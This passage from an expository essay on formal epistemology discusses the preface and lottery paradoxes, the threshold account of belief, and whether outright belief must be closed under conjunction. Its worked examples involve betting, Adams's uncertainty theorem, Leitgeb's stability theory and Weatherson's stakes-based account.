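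Makinson found his own paradox in 1964, when he was a graduate student and didn't know about Kyburg's work. He was reading a textbook on the foundations of mathematics whose author admitted in the preface that some errors must remain. The author presumably believed every statement he made in the book, yet he also believed that at least one was false. In a 1965 note, "The Paradox of the Preface", Makinson argued that such an author is rational even though his beliefs can't all be true. Frank Ramsey had come close to the same point in a 1929 manuscript, where he remarked that we can be nearly certain of each of several claims and also nearly certain that one of them is false.

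The threshold account can explain the author's state of mind. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims and the author has a credence of 0.99 in each. His credence that they are all true is about 0.05, so his credence that the book contains a mistake is about 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9, he believes each claim and also believes the preface's statement that the book contains a mistake. If all the claims instead came from a single source that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, his credence that they are all true would be 0.99, and he would not believe the preface.

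This result is stronger than the failure of closure. The assistant with ten answers at 0.95 believes neither that they are all right nor that at least one is wrong, since its credence in a mistake is only about 0.40, so its outright beliefs could all be true. As we add independent answers at the same credence, it will come to believe that the list contains a mistake once the list reaches 45 answers. With 3 to 44 answers, it has no outright belief about whether the whole list is right.

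The lottery therefore differs from the preface because its rules guarantee that exactly one of the player's beliefs about the tickets is false. The author's only reason to expect a mistake in his book is his experience that books of this length usually contain some. The player's only evidence about her ticket is the odds, whereas the author may have checked each claim against its source. Silva, in *The Lockean Thesis*, treats the problem of merely statistical evidence as a separate difficulty for the threshold account. Someone moved by that problem can say that the player never believed her ticket would lose, but it is much harder to say that the author never believed what he wrote.

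Kyburg and Makinson also drew different conclusions. Kyburg thought we should give up closure, or at least restrict it, while Makinson thought it can be rational to hold beliefs that can't all be true. As Makinson points out, these conclusions are compatible, and each example helps answer an easy objection to the other. We can't blame the failure of closure entirely on the use of numbers, because the preface makes sense without them, and since the lottery is precise, the vagueness of everyday talk can't fully explain the inconsistent beliefs.

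In *Beliefs and Probabilities* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Clermont objects that the preface only seems to conflict with the book, because the statements in the book express beliefs, while the preface expresses a probability based on past experience. A defender of the threshold account can't use this reply, because on that account the preface passes the same test for belief as the statements in the book.

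### Failed closure is not incoherence

An agent who will bet on each claim but not on their conjunction is not vulnerable to a Dutch book, as long as her credences are coherent. In the race with three equal horses, she has a credence of 1/3 in each horse winning. These credences add up to 1, and the failure of closure follows from them.

Suppose an opponent tries to guarantee himself a profit by selling the assistant ten tickets on its separate answers at 95 cents each and buying from it a ticket on all ten for 60 cents. If all the answers are right, the assistant makes 50 cents on the separate tickets and loses 40 on the joint one, for a gain of 10 cents. If exactly one is wrong, it loses 50 cents on the separate tickets but keeps the 60 cents from the joint one, and again gains 10 cents. It loses money only if two or more answers are wrong. By contrast, the agent who priced two claims at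 0.90 each and their conjunction at 0.60 lost money whatever happened. A joint price of 0.60 is too low for those two claims but about right for ten independent claims at 0.95.

Inconsistent beliefs are also different from incoherent credences. Outright beliefs are inconsistent if they can't all be true, and the lottery player's can't. But suppose that for each of her beliefs, including the belief that some ticket will win, she pays 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the belief is true. She spends 900,000 dollars and 90 cents. Exactly one of her bets fails, so she collects a million dollars and is certain to make a profit of more than 99,000 dollars, even though her beliefs are inconsistent.

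If she also obeyed closure, she would believe that no ticket will win, and on the threshold account she would pay 90 cents for a bet on that, even though the bet can't pay out. So, given the threshold account and her beliefs about the separate tickets, *obeying* closure exposes her to a sure loss. An opponent of the account will reply that she shouldn't have held all those beliefs.

Some patterns of yes-or-no belief do reveal incoherence, even without numbers. Van Eijck and Renne adapt an example with seven possibilities, which we can treat as horses in a race, *a* to *g*. Suppose an agent with a threshold of one half believes that the winner is among *e*, *f* and *g*, and believes the same of six other trios: *abg*, *adf*, *bde*, *ace*, *cdg* and *bcf*. For each trio, she doesn't believe that the winner is among the other four horses. Her beliefs satisfy every principle in the first table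 that holds on the threshold account. But each horse belongs to exactly three of the seven trios. If she pays 50 cents for a dollar ticket on each trio, she spends $3.50 and gets back $3, whichever horse wins. She violates closure, as the lottery player does, but no coherent credences could support all her bets.

To rule out cases like hers, we need more principles. At a threshold of one half, one of them is "strong commitment". If an agent doesn't believe that a claim is false, she believes any weaker claim that leaves room for some further possibility. For example, someone about to roll a fair die doesn't believe that the result won't be odd, because her credence in an odd number is exactly one half. So she believes that it will be odd or a two. In symbols, with ∨ for "or", the principle is

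(¬B¬X ∧ ¬K¬(¬X ∧ Y)) → B(X ∨ Y).

Van Eijck shows that the principle fails for higher thresholds. An agent with a threshold of 0.9 doesn't believe that a fair die won't land on one, since her credence in that is only 5/6. But she also doesn't believe that it will land on one or two, since her credence in that is only 1/3.

The principle that catches the agent with seven horses comes from the logician Dana Scott. Take two lists with the same number of claims, and suppose an agent is certain that the second list contains at least as many truths as the first, however things turn out. Suppose also that she believes one claim on the first list and doesn't believe that any of the others on it is false. Then she must believe at least one claim on the second list. The reason is that her credences in the claims on a list add up to the number of truths she expects it to contain. She expects more than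 half of the first list to be true, so she must expect the same of the second, and at least one claim on it must have a credence above one half. If the lists are X₁ to Xₘ and Y₁ to Yₘ, the principle is

(K(at least as many Ys as Xs are true) ∧ BX₁ ∧ ¬B¬X₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬B¬Xₘ) → (BY₁ ∨ … ∨ BYₘ).

For the agent with seven horses, the first list is the trios and the second is the foursomes they leave out. Whichever horse wins, it is in three of the trios and four of the foursomes. She believes every claim on the first list and none on the second, so she violates the principle.

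Van Eijck and Renne credit Wolfgang Lenzen with proving in 1980 that if an agent's beliefs about a finite set of possibilities satisfy all these principles, some coherent set of credences fits those beliefs at a threshold of one half. In 2014 they left open which principles would be enough for higher thresholds. But a weaker version of Scott's principle holds there. If an agent believes *every* claim on the first list, and is certain that the second contains at least as many truths as the first, it must believe at least one claim on the second. So even at a threshold of 0.9, we can sometimes find out that an agent is incoherent just by asking which bets it would take.

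## Can a rational believer do without closure under conjunction?

Coherent credences can support beliefs that can't all be true, but this doesn't show that a sensible person should be content with such beliefs. We use beliefs to reason, argue and inform other people, and it is hard to see how we could do any of this with beliefs we aren't allowed to combine. Kyburg and his fellow philosophers Richard Foley and David Christensen think a rational believer can do without closure under conjunction. Simon Evnine thinks it is rational to believe the conjunction of everything one believes.

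### The historian's prize

Christensen's best example, in *Putting Logic in its Place* (2004), is a historian called Professor X. Talbott (2005) retells the case in a review of the book. X has just published a book and believes every statement in it. He also believes that every earlier book in his field, including his own, contained several errors. His colleagues Y and Z check details more carefully than he does, yet he is sure that readers will find errors in their new books too. If X obeys closure, he must believe that his new book has no errors, which would be absurd given what he knows.

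Christensen then supposes that a society offers a medal and a large sum of money for any substantial history book in which nobody finds an error within a year. If X believed that his book was free of errors, he might turn down a good deal on a used car, expecting the prize money to buy him the car he really wants. Turning down the deal would amount to a very bad bet on the conjunction of all the claims in the book.

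X could avoid the problem by no longer believing some of his statements, but he has no reason to pick any particular ones. If he stopped believing all of them, he would have no opinions left about his own subject. Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Acceptance*, describes the same difficulty in science. A researcher can be sure that any given measurement is accurate to within three standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the typical size of an error). She can be equally sure that a thousand measurements will include at least one that isn't. If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, each measurement has about a 99.7 percent chance of falling within the limits, but the chance that all thousand do is about 7 percent. The standard advice is to remove the faulty belief, but she often can't tell which measurement to reject.

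Kyburg prefers to speak of "acceptance", which means treating a claim as true across some range of decisions, so that within that range it is no longer something to bet on. Suppose an agent faces only decisions in which the ratio of possible loss to possible gain lies between 1:3 and 3:1. A credence of 0.75 then leads her to the same choices as certainty would, so she may as well treat the claim as true. But if she accepts two independent claims, each with credence 0.75, her credence in their conjunction is only about 0.56. If she treated the conjunction as true, she would be willing to risk three dollars to win one on it, and she would lose 75 cents on average. Her reason for accepting each claim is therefore not a reason for accepting their conjunction.

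In *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013), Kyburg says that if he were asked whether a particular ticket would win a lottery of the right size, he would simply say no. If asked whether two particular tickets would both lose, he would say that he didn't know, and give the probability. The threshold account recommends the same answers. With ten tickets and a threshold of 0.9, his credence that one particular ticket will lose is 0.9, which meets the threshold, but his credence that two will both lose is only 0.8.

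### Beliefs as premises

The main argument for closure is based on how we use beliefs. Genin notes that most philosophers expect someone who believes a claim to accept it as a premise in reasoning and planning. Someone who believes both A and B then has two premises, and "A and B" follows from them in one step. If she can't take that step, it is unclear in what sense both were available to her as premises.

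Kowalewska (2021), in *Reasoning Without the Conjunction Closure*, illustrates the problem with a conversation. A woman says she can go for a walk if she has a free afternoon and the weather is good. She believes she will be free tomorrow, and she believes the weather will be good. But when her friend suggests meeting tomorrow, she objects that she never said she believed both things together. Nobody talks like this, and we would suspect her of looking for an excuse.

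In his 1999 article *Believing Conjunctions*, Evnine explains why this is so odd by suggesting that, in normal circumstances, believing a conjunction just *is* believing its conjuncts. If so, the woman already believes that she will be free in good weather, and she has no further step to refuse. Closure is then more like a fact about what belief is than a rule of good reasoning that someone could break.

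The suggestion is plausible for two claims, but much less plausible for Professor X's whole book. It also conflicts with the simplest betting account, on which the assistant believes each of its ten answers but refuses the single ticket on all of them. Evnine could reply that tickets are a bad test of belief. The example of the woman with the free afternoon doesn't help us decide who is right, because someone who is fairly sure of two claims will usually be willing to bet on both together.

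Inconsistent beliefs cause a separate problem in argument. We often criticise people by showing that their beliefs lead to a contradiction. If Professor X can reply that he always expected some of his beliefs to be false, it seems he could say this to any critic. And in classical logic every claim follows from inconsistent premises, so if X could use all his beliefs at once, he could "prove" that Napoleon won at Waterloo.

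Closure also seems to apply to what we tell other people. Suppose a witness says that the car was red and later says that the driver was alone. If a lawyer then asks whether the car was red *and* the driver was alone, the witness can hardly say that she has no view. By making the two statements, she seems to have committed herself to their conjunction.

According to Kowalewska, Foley argued in 1992 that we can manage without reasoning from beliefs, because we can reason with other attitudes, such as acceptance. She objects that this leaves belief with very little use, and that the other attitudes may also fail to be closed under conjunction, as Kyburg's version of acceptance does.

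### How doubt spreads through an argument

It would be better to show that we can reason from several beliefs without closure. The logician Ernest Adams did much of the work needed for this. Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the uncertainties transmitted from premises to conclusions in deductive inferences*, use the word "uncertainty" for doubt. They state a theorem about valid arguments, which are arguments whose conclusion must be true if all the premises are. The uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. Writing *u*(X) for the uncertainty of X, if the premises A₁ to Aₙ together imply C, then

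*u*(C) ≤ *u*(A₁) + *u*(A₂) + … + *u*(Aₙ).

If an argument is valid, our doubt about the conclusion can't exceed the sum of our doubts about the premises. This is because in every possibility where the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false too. So every possibility that adds to our doubt about the conclusion also adds to our doubt about at least one premise, and we count it at least once when we add up our doubts about the premises.

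Adams's version covers every valid argument. Boole's result about conjunctions, which Makinson uses, is the special case in which the conclusion is the conjunction of the premises. For example, suppose someone has a credence of 0.98 that the museum is open on Mondays and 0.97 that today is Monday. Her doubts of 0.02 and 0.03 add up to 0.05, so her credence that the museum is open today should be at least 0.95, even if she doesn't know whether the premises are independent.

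The table shows the lowest credence in the conclusion that is compatible with a given credence in each premise.

| Number of uncertain premises | If each has credence 0.99 | If each has credence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.80 | No guarantee |
| 100 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

With two premises at 0.95, the conclusion is at most slightly less probable than either premise, but with twenty, the theorem allows it to have probability zero. These are worst cases. To find out whether the conclusion is more probable than the figure in the table, we have to look at how the premises are related or find independent evidence for the conclusion.

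Kowalewska compares this build-up of small errors to the failure of an American Patriot missile system in Saudi Arabia in 1991. Its clock drifted by about a ten-millionth of a second every tenth of a second. After a hundred hours the clock was off by 0.34 seconds, so the system's estimate of an incoming missile's position was off by about half a kilometre. It failed to detect the missile, and 28 people died. Doubts about premises may overlap rather than always adding up as these clock errors do, but they too can be harmless individually and matter a great deal together.

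The theorem's lower bound on credence in the conclusion depends on the number of uncertain premises, regardless of how many steps the proof takes. A proof with fifty valid steps from two premises at 0.99 each still gives a conclusion with a credence of at least 0.98, provided that it uses no other uncertain premises.

We can also use the theorem to see when a contradiction should worry us. A contradiction has an uncertainty of 1, so if several premises imply one, our doubts about them must add up to at least 1. Suppose a critic derives a contradiction from three of Professor X's beliefs. If X's credences are coherent, he must have a doubt of at least a third about one of the three, so with a threshold of 0.9 he has to give up at least one of those beliefs. Kyburg points out that at a threshold of 1 − ε, it takes at least 1/ε accepted premises to derive a contradiction, which means ten premises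 at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99.

So Professor X can't dismiss every critic by saying that he expected some mistakes. He can say it only when the contradiction depends on a large number of his beliefs, as it does when someone combines the whole book with its preface. He also can't use his beliefs to prove that Napoleon won at Waterloo, because he may draw conclusions from only a few of them at a time, and no small group of them implies anything he is certain is false.

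Christensen's reply to the worry about deduction is similar. If we learn that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human, logic requires our credence that Socrates is mortal to be at least as high as our credence in the two premises together. On this view, logic governs credences directly, and arguments can still change our minds even if outright belief isn't closed. Adams's theorem makes the reply more useful because it gives a lower bound on our credence in the premises together from our credence in each.

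### Working with seven levels of confidence

People don't usually add up their doubts before deciding whether to go for a walk. A critic could therefore accept the mathematics and still say that ordinary reasoning depends on closure. In reply, Kowalewska replaces exact credences with seven levels of confidence. "Certain" stands for 1, "almost certain" for 0.9, "quite confident" for 0.7 and "no clue" for 0.5. The other three levels cover confidence that a claim is false. She rounds other credences to the nearest level, except that only a credence of exactly 1 counts as certainty that a claim is true, and only 0 as certainty that it is false.

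Suppose that a person believes whatever she places above "no clue". If several claims are independent, she can believe their conjunction as long as it satisfies either of two rules:

- At most one claim is "quite confident", at most one is "almost certain", and the rest are certain.
- At most four claims are "almost certain", and the rest are certain.

In the walk example, the woman is almost certain that she will have a free afternoon, quite confident that the weather will be good, and certain that she can go if both are true. The first rule applies, so she should believe that both are true and conclude that she can go. The rule works because 0.9 × 0.7 is 0.63, which is closer to 0.7 than to 0.5, so she can be quite confident of the conclusion. If she were only quite confident of each, the product would be 0.49, which rounds to 0.5, or "no clue", and she would be right not to promise anything.

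When claims aren't independent, Kowalewska has the reasoner rate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Suppose the woman might be too tired to go, so that even with a free afternoon and good weather she is only almost certain that she will be able to. She then has two claims at "almost certain" and one at "quite confident", and neither rule applies. The product is about 0.57, which rounds down to "no clue", though an exact reasoner with a threshold of one half would still believe she could go. If the assistant's ten answers all come from an almanac that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the assistant can rate the first answer "almost certain" and the other nine "certain" given the first, and so be almost certain that all ten are true.

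Kowalewska tested the method by simulating 10,000 conjunctions, each made of two to four independent claims with credences drawn at random between 0.5 and 1. She counted a conjunction as deserving belief if the product of its claims' exact credences was above 0.5. She then compared how well closure and her method identified these conjunctions.

| Method | Correct verdicts | Believed conjunctions that deserved belief | Deserving conjunctions that were believed |
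|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | 32% | 32% | 100% |
| Seven levels | 87% | 98% | 59% |
| Fifteen levels | 93% | 99.7% | 77% |

The seven-level method almost never recommends an improbable conjunction, but it misses about two in five of the probable ones. Adding levels makes it more accurate but harder to use, since fifteen levels require eighteen rules instead of two.

Closure does badly here partly because so many of the simulated beliefs were weak. If every credence had been at least 0.9, closure would have made no mistakes, because even four independent claims at 0.9 have a joint probability of about 0.66. But raising the threshold along with the credences doesn't help. When Kowalewska required a credence of 0.95 for belief, closure was right only about 22 percent of the time. As Makinson's work suggests, closure is reliable for short lists of claims with credences well above the threshold,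 which may be why it seems so natural in everyday life. A defender of closure will also object to the scoring, which assumes that a conjunction deserves belief only if it is probable.

### What the replies leave open

Adams's theorem and Kowalewska's levels answer the objection that we can't reason from several premises without closure, but they don't fully answer Kowalewska's own complaint that Foley gives belief too small a role. In the walk example, the woman reasons with her levels of confidence. If she remembered only that she believed each claim, she couldn't tell whether to combine them. She also has to remember how sure she was of her conclusion, because otherwise she might use it in the next argument as if it were certain. Outright belief is still useful as a summary, but someone who wants it to replace credences in reasoning has good reason to be disappointed.

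Talbott raises a different problem for Christensen, which is that people can't have perfectly coherent credences either. Even people with statistical training make mistakes in simple cases. A psychologist who knew this and still insisted that his own credences were perfectly coherent would look as foolish as Professor X expecting to win the prize. But the two cases aren't quite alike, because closure requires X to believe that everything in his book is true. Whether the psychologist is coherent is an ordinary fact about his mind, so coherence doesn't require him to be confident of it.

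Talbott's mathematical examples are harder to answer. The laws of probability require certainty about every logical truth, and Christensen's ideal reasoner would also know the trillionth digit of pi without looking it up. A sensible person who hasn't looked it up gives each possible digit a credence of about 0.1. Similarly, Andrew Wiles produced a new proof of Fermat's Last Theorem after a colleague found an error in his first. It would then have been irrational for him to be as confident in the theorem as in the premises of his new proof, since he might have made another mistake.

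Adams's theorem assumes coherent credences, so it leaves no room for doubt about whether an argument is valid. In practice, we can treat "there is no mistake in this reasoning" as one more uncertain premise. If we have credence 0.99 in each of two premises and 0.95 that the reasoning is sound, we would want a credence of at least 0.93 in the conclusion. This seems like good advice, but the theorem alone doesn't justify it, because a perfectly coherent reasoner would have no such doubts.

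The objection about assertion also survives in part. In Kowalewska's revised version of the conversation, the woman says that she may have to see a doctor tomorrow and that yesterday's forecast was wrong. Her friend understands why she won't commit herself, but only because she has explained how unsure she is. If she had said just that she would be free and that the weather would be good, it would still be strange for her to refuse to say both together, even if her credences justified it. We can use a betting account to determine which claims she believes, but we need a separate account of what she takes responsibility for when she states them.

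## Can a betting account be changed so that closure holds?

We can restore closure by changing the betting account, but each change also affects which bets a believer has to accept. The simplest change is to count only certainty as belief. Other changes let the threshold vary with the believer's other credences or with the choices she faces. The most drastic change defines belief by its use in reasoning instead of by bets.

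### Believing only what is certain

If outright belief is credence 1, closure holds for every finite list, because doubts of zero add up to zero. (Infinite lists are different. If a dart is equally likely to land on any point of a board, each point has probability zero. We should then have credence 1, for each point, that the dart will miss it, though it will hit one of them.)

The AGM postulates, named after the logicians Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, are the best-known rules for revising outright beliefs. One of them is that learning something compatible with everything you believe shouldn't make you give up any of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gärdenfors proved in 1986 that the certainty account obeys all the postulates if the agent updates by conditioning. To condition on evidence is to drop the possibilities it rules out and scale up the probabilities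 of the rest in proportion until they add up to 1.

In 1995 the philosopher Roorda raised three objections to treating belief as credence 1. The encyclopedia explains them with the belief that Millard Fillmore was the thirteenth president of the United States. First, someone with credence 1 in this should accept a bet that wins her a dollar if it's true and costs her a million if it's false, but most people who believe it would sensibly refuse. Second, she can't be more confident that Fillmore either was or wasn't a president than that he was the thirteenth. Third, she can't change her mind by conditioning on what she learns, because her credence stays at 1 unless she learns something she had given no chance at all.

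The certainty account is still useful because we often treat some facts in a betting problem as fixed, such as that exactly one horse will win. An agent can combine those facts freely.

### Belief that survives new evidence

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb requires less than certainty for belief. On his stability theory, which he has developed since 2013, a believer's credence must be high and stay high as she learns more. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) defines a claim as stable, for any threshold of at least one half, if its probability stays above the threshold after conditioning on any evidence that doesn't rule the claim out. The basic version uses a threshold of one half. The believer's strongest belief, the conjunction of everything she believes, must be stable, and she believes whatever follows from it.

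Suppose the assistant is sure that a bridge opened in 1932, 1933 or 1934, and its credences in the three years are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. With a fixed threshold of 0.7, it believes that the bridge opened in 1932 or 1933 (credence 0.85) and that it opened in 1932 or 1934 (credence 0.75). Together these beliefs imply that the bridge opened in 1932, but the assistant doesn't believe that, because its credence is only 0.6, so closure fails.

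To apply Leitgeb's test, we look for the most damaging evidence compatible with each claim. "1932" starts at 0.6, and compatible evidence can only raise it by ruling out other years, so it is stable. Learning that the year wasn't 1932 does the most damage to "1932 or 1933". That leaves 0.25 for 1933 and 0.15 for 1934, so the claim falls to 0.25/0.40, or 0.625, which is still above one half, so it is stable too. The same evidence lowers "1932 or 1934" to 0.375, so that claim is not stable.

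| Threshold | Uncertain claims the assistant believes | Does closure hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5, up to 0.6 | "1932", "1932 or 1933", "1932 or 1934" | Yes |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.75 | "1932 or 1933", "1932 or 1934" | No |
| Above 0.75, up to 0.85 | "1932 or 1933" | Yes |
| Above 0.85 | None | Yes |

Closure holds if the threshold for belief is set at the assistant's credence in either of the two stable claims, 0.6 or 0.85. At 0.85, the assistant believes only what follows from "1932 or 1933". Any other claim leaves out at least one of those years, which takes away at least 0.25, and can add only 1934, which has a credence of 0.15. Its credence is therefore at most 0.75. At 0.6, the assistant also believes "1932 or 1934". That claim isn't stable, but it follows from "1932", and only the strongest belief has to be stable.

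The best argument for the theory is another of Leitgeb's theorems. If an agent obeys the AGM postulates and believes only claims whose probability is above some level of at least one half, her beliefs must meet his stability condition at that level. Suppose the assistant believes "1932 or 1933" and then learns that the year wasn't 1932. With the threshold fixed at 0.85, it would have to drop the belief, although the news was compatible with it. On Leitgeb's theory it can keep the belief, because the threshold can fall to 0.625. But then we can no longer infer from the assistant's belief at what odds it will bet. Before the news it would have paid 85 cents for a dollar ticket on the claim, and now it will pay at most 62.5 cents.

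### When a threshold gives closure

Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, work out exactly when a threshold gives closure. An agent's credences have a "step" at a possibility if that possibility is more likely than all the less likely ones put together, provided that there are some. The bridge example has a step at 1932, because 0.6 is more than 0.25 plus 0.15, and another at 1933, because 0.25 is more than 0.15. They prove that if an agent gives every possibility some chance, her credences need at least one step for a threshold between one half and 1 to give her a closed set of beliefs that goes beyond what she is certain of. Each step gives one such set.

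They also show how much confidence closure requires. If an agent's strongest belief leaves *n* possibilities open, her credence in it must be greater than *n*/(*n* + 1), because each of those possibilities has to be more likely than everything she has ruled out combined. She needs a credence above 2/3 if she leaves two years open, and above 0.99 if she leaves 99 possibilities open.

Strangely, this means the assistant can believe all ten of its answers or none of them, if the answers are independent and it has a credence of 0.95 in each. There are 1,024 ways for the ten answers to be right or wrong. The most likely is that all ten are right, with a probability of about 0.60, more than all the others combined. So the assistant can believe the whole list with a threshold of about 0.60. If that threshold seems too low, the next stable claim is that at least two of the ten are right, which doesn't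 imply that any particular answer is right.

Adding more questions can stop the assistant from believing any of its answers. If it has thirteen independent answers and a credence of 0.95 in each, its credence that they are all right is about 0.51, so it can still believe them all. With fourteen, that credence is about 0.49, and it can't believe any of them. But if we consider just one of the fourteen questions, the only possibilities are that the answer is right or wrong, and the assistant can believe that it is right. What the assistant believes therefore depends on how finely we divide up the possibilities, even when its credences stay the same.

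In a fair lottery, the player can believe even less. Suppose she believes that ticket 1 will lose, and then learns that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. This is compatible with her belief, but her credence that ticket 1 will lose is now exactly one half, and it needs to be above one half. So she can't believe of any particular ticket that it will lose, however many tickets there are. Many people will be happy with this result, since they never thought that a player should believe her ticket will lose. She could believe that ticket 1 will lose if she distinguished only "ticket 1 wins" from "some other ticket wins".

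The result is harder to welcome in an example from the philosophers Kelly and Lin, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A doctor thinks that her patient has a 1/2 chance of surviving exactly one month, a 1/4 chance of surviving exactly two, a 1/8 chance of surviving exactly three, and so on. Her credence that he will survive at most twelve months is above 0.999. But if she believed this and then learned that he had survived at least twelve, her credence that he would survive no longer would be exactly one half. The same problem arises for any other limit, so she can't believe anything about his survival except what is certain. Yet if she becomes very slightly surer that he will survive exactly one month, and correspondingly less sure that he will survive exactly three, she can believe that he will survive at most two. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic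 States* argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life, and the doctor example makes this charge hard to resist.

Under Lin and Kelly's rule, an agent rules out an answer to a question when some other answer is more than a fixed number of times as likely. If that number is 1,023, the doctor can believe that the patient will survive at most ten months, because exactly one month is 1,024 times as likely as exactly eleven. Closure holds, but an agent can believe a claim it would pay almost nothing to bet on. Suppose the assistant gives each of a hundred independent answers a probability of 0.95, and the fixed number is 10. A list with no mistakes is 19 times as likely as a list with one particular mistake, and the ratio is even higher for any particular combination of several mistakes. The assistant therefore rules out every possibility that contains a mistake and believes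 that all hundred answers are right, although it wouldn't pay a cent for a ticket that pays a dollar if they are.

### Changing the credences instead

Flaminio and colleagues also show how an agent can reach a closed set of beliefs by revising her credences. Take a claim X that falls short of the threshold *t*. The agent raises her credence in X to exactly *t*, scaling up the possibilities in which X is true and scaling down the others, each in proportion. Among all the ways of raising X to *t*, this one stays closest to her old credences on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Her new beliefs are closed if her old credence in X was less than

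*m* × *t*/(1 − *t*),

where *m* is her old credence in the least likely possibility in which X is true.

In the bridge example, let *t* be 0.7 and X be "1932". Then *m* is 0.6 and the limit is 1.4, so the condition holds. The assistant raises its credence in "1932" from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers the other two to 0.1875 and 0.1125. It now believes only "1932" and everything that follows from it.

This is reasonable if the assistant has found a fairly reliable source that gives 1932. The paper presents the method as a way of taking in new information. Without new information, it is a bad way to repair closure, because the assistant would now pay 70 cents for a ticket worth 60 cents on its evidence, an expected loss of 10 cents by its old credences.

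The change is more obviously arbitrary with a lottery. If there are ten tickets and the threshold is 0.9, the player believes of each ticket that it will lose. She could get closure by raising her credence that the winner is among tickets 1 to 8 from 0.8 to 0.9. She would then still believe that tickets 9 and 10 will lose, but no longer believe it of any of the other eight. Nothing about the lottery favours those eight tickets, so she would have no reason to think them likelier to win than the other two.

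### Letting the stakes decide

Brian Weatherson (2024), in the book chapter *Belief*, makes belief depend on the questions and choices at hand. Roughly, to believe a claim is to be able to take it for granted when addressing them. First, there must be some possible choice in which the agent would take the claim as given, comparing her options only in possibilities where it is true. Second, for every question that currently interests her, she must be disposed to give the same answer whether or not we tell her to assume the claim.

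For example, suppose Erwin thinks that the Battle of Agincourt was in 1415. If we ask him how many full centuries ago it was, he says six. He gives the same answer, for the same reasons, if we ask him to assume that the battle was in 1415. Then someone offers him a bet that will do some good if the battle was in 1415 and condemn everyone to misery if it wasn't. He refuses because he might have the date wrong, but he would accept if he assumed the date was right. So, while he is considering the bet, he doesn't believe that the battle was in 1415.

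An earlier version of Weatherson's account, from 2005, used a lower standard for claims that made no difference to anything the agent was interested in. She believed such a claim if she thought it more likely than not. The philosophers Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder pointed out that someone relaxing by a stream, with no interest in dice, would then believe that the next roll of a die will be from 1 to 4, although he knows the probability is only 2/3. Closure would also fail for beliefs like this, as it does on the threshold account. The new account avoids this because there is no choice in which he would simply ignore the chance of a 5 or a 6.

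The best argument for making belief depend on the stakes is that it keeps what people believe consistent with how they should act. Ross and Schroeder imagine Stella, who is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam. She is offered a bet that pays a penny if steel is stronger and kills her if it isn't. If she believes that steel is stronger, and that if it is, she will win a penny and lose nothing, she should conclude that she will win a penny and lose nothing. She would like a penny, so she should take the bet. Weatherson says she stops believing that steel is stronger while the bet is on offer. Ross and Schroeder find this implausible, since she has learned nothing new about steel. Weatherson agrees that it is odd but thinks it would be odder for her to keep all these beliefs and turn down the penny.

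His argument uses one instance of closure, because Stella has to put her two beliefs together. He doesn't offer a general principle, and the single ticket on the assistant's ten answers shows why one is hard to state. If each answer independently has a 0.95 probability of being right, the ticket is worth about 60 cents, so the assistant refuses to pay 90. If it assumes that any one answer is right, the ticket is still worth only about 63 cents, so it still refuses. But if it assumes that all ten are right, the ticket is worth a dollar and it should buy. So if we compare only its decisions, closure fails, because each answer meets the second condition but their conjunction doesn't.

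But Weatherson also requires the agent's reasons for her decision to be the same whether or not she assumes the claim, except that the claim itself may be one of her reasons when she doesn't assume it. The assistant refuses the ticket because any of its ten answers might be wrong, so its reasoning includes possibilities in which the first answer is wrong. In his view, someone who reasons this way is treating the claim as an open question and doesn't believe it. So when the assistant considers a bet on the conjunction, it temporarily stops believing any of the ten answers, and closure holds only because it has none of those beliefs to combine.

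Even a bet on one answer can have this effect. If the assistant refuses to pay 97 cents for a ticket on its first answer, it doesn't believe that answer while it considers the offer, since it would buy the ticket if it assumed the answer was right. Asking for an exact price is even more disruptive. Weatherson notes that we can take less for granted when we have to give a more precise number, and the assistant would price the ticket at a dollar if it assumed its answer was right, but at 95 cents if it didn't. On this account, we can't find out whether the assistant believes its answer by asking for an exact price, because asking makes it stop believing the answer.

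### Belief as a premise

If what matters is whether an agent takes a claim for granted, we could define belief as using a claim as a premise in reasoning, and treat bets as one kind of evidence of that use. Weatherson gives the example of a choice between two free bets. One pays 50 dollars if the Boston Red Sox win baseball's World Series this year, and the other pays 60 dollars if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004. Sully remembers that the Red Sox won in 2004, so he concludes that the second bet can't do worse and might do better. Mack thinks they very probably won in 2004 but allows that it might have been 2005, so he concludes that the second bet is probably better. Both choose the second bet, but only Sully uses the 2004 win as a premise.

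In a 2019 passage that Weatherson quotes, Julia Staffel says that someone who relies on an outright belief rules out the possibility that it is false, while someone who relies on a high credence leaves that possibility open. A person can also give something probability zero without ruling it out. If a free ticket pays a prize when a dart hits one particular point on a board, its expected value is zero, but it makes sense to take it because it might pay and can't cost us anything. Someone who had ruled out that point would see no reason to take the ticket. Weatherson uses an argument of this kind to show that even credence 1 may not be enough for belief, though he admits that its premise, that a claim with probability 1 might still be false, is controversial.

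A premise account can also distinguish between claims that are equally probable. In an example from Lara Buchak (2014), a bus hits a parked car during the night. In one version, the blue company runs 90 percent of the local buses. In the other, it runs half of them, but a witness who is right 90 percent of the time says that the bus was blue. The probability that the bus was blue is 0.9 in both versions, yet many people would believe it only in the second. No account based only on credences can explain the difference. A premise account can at least describe it, since people might be willing to reason from what the witness said but not from the share of buses.

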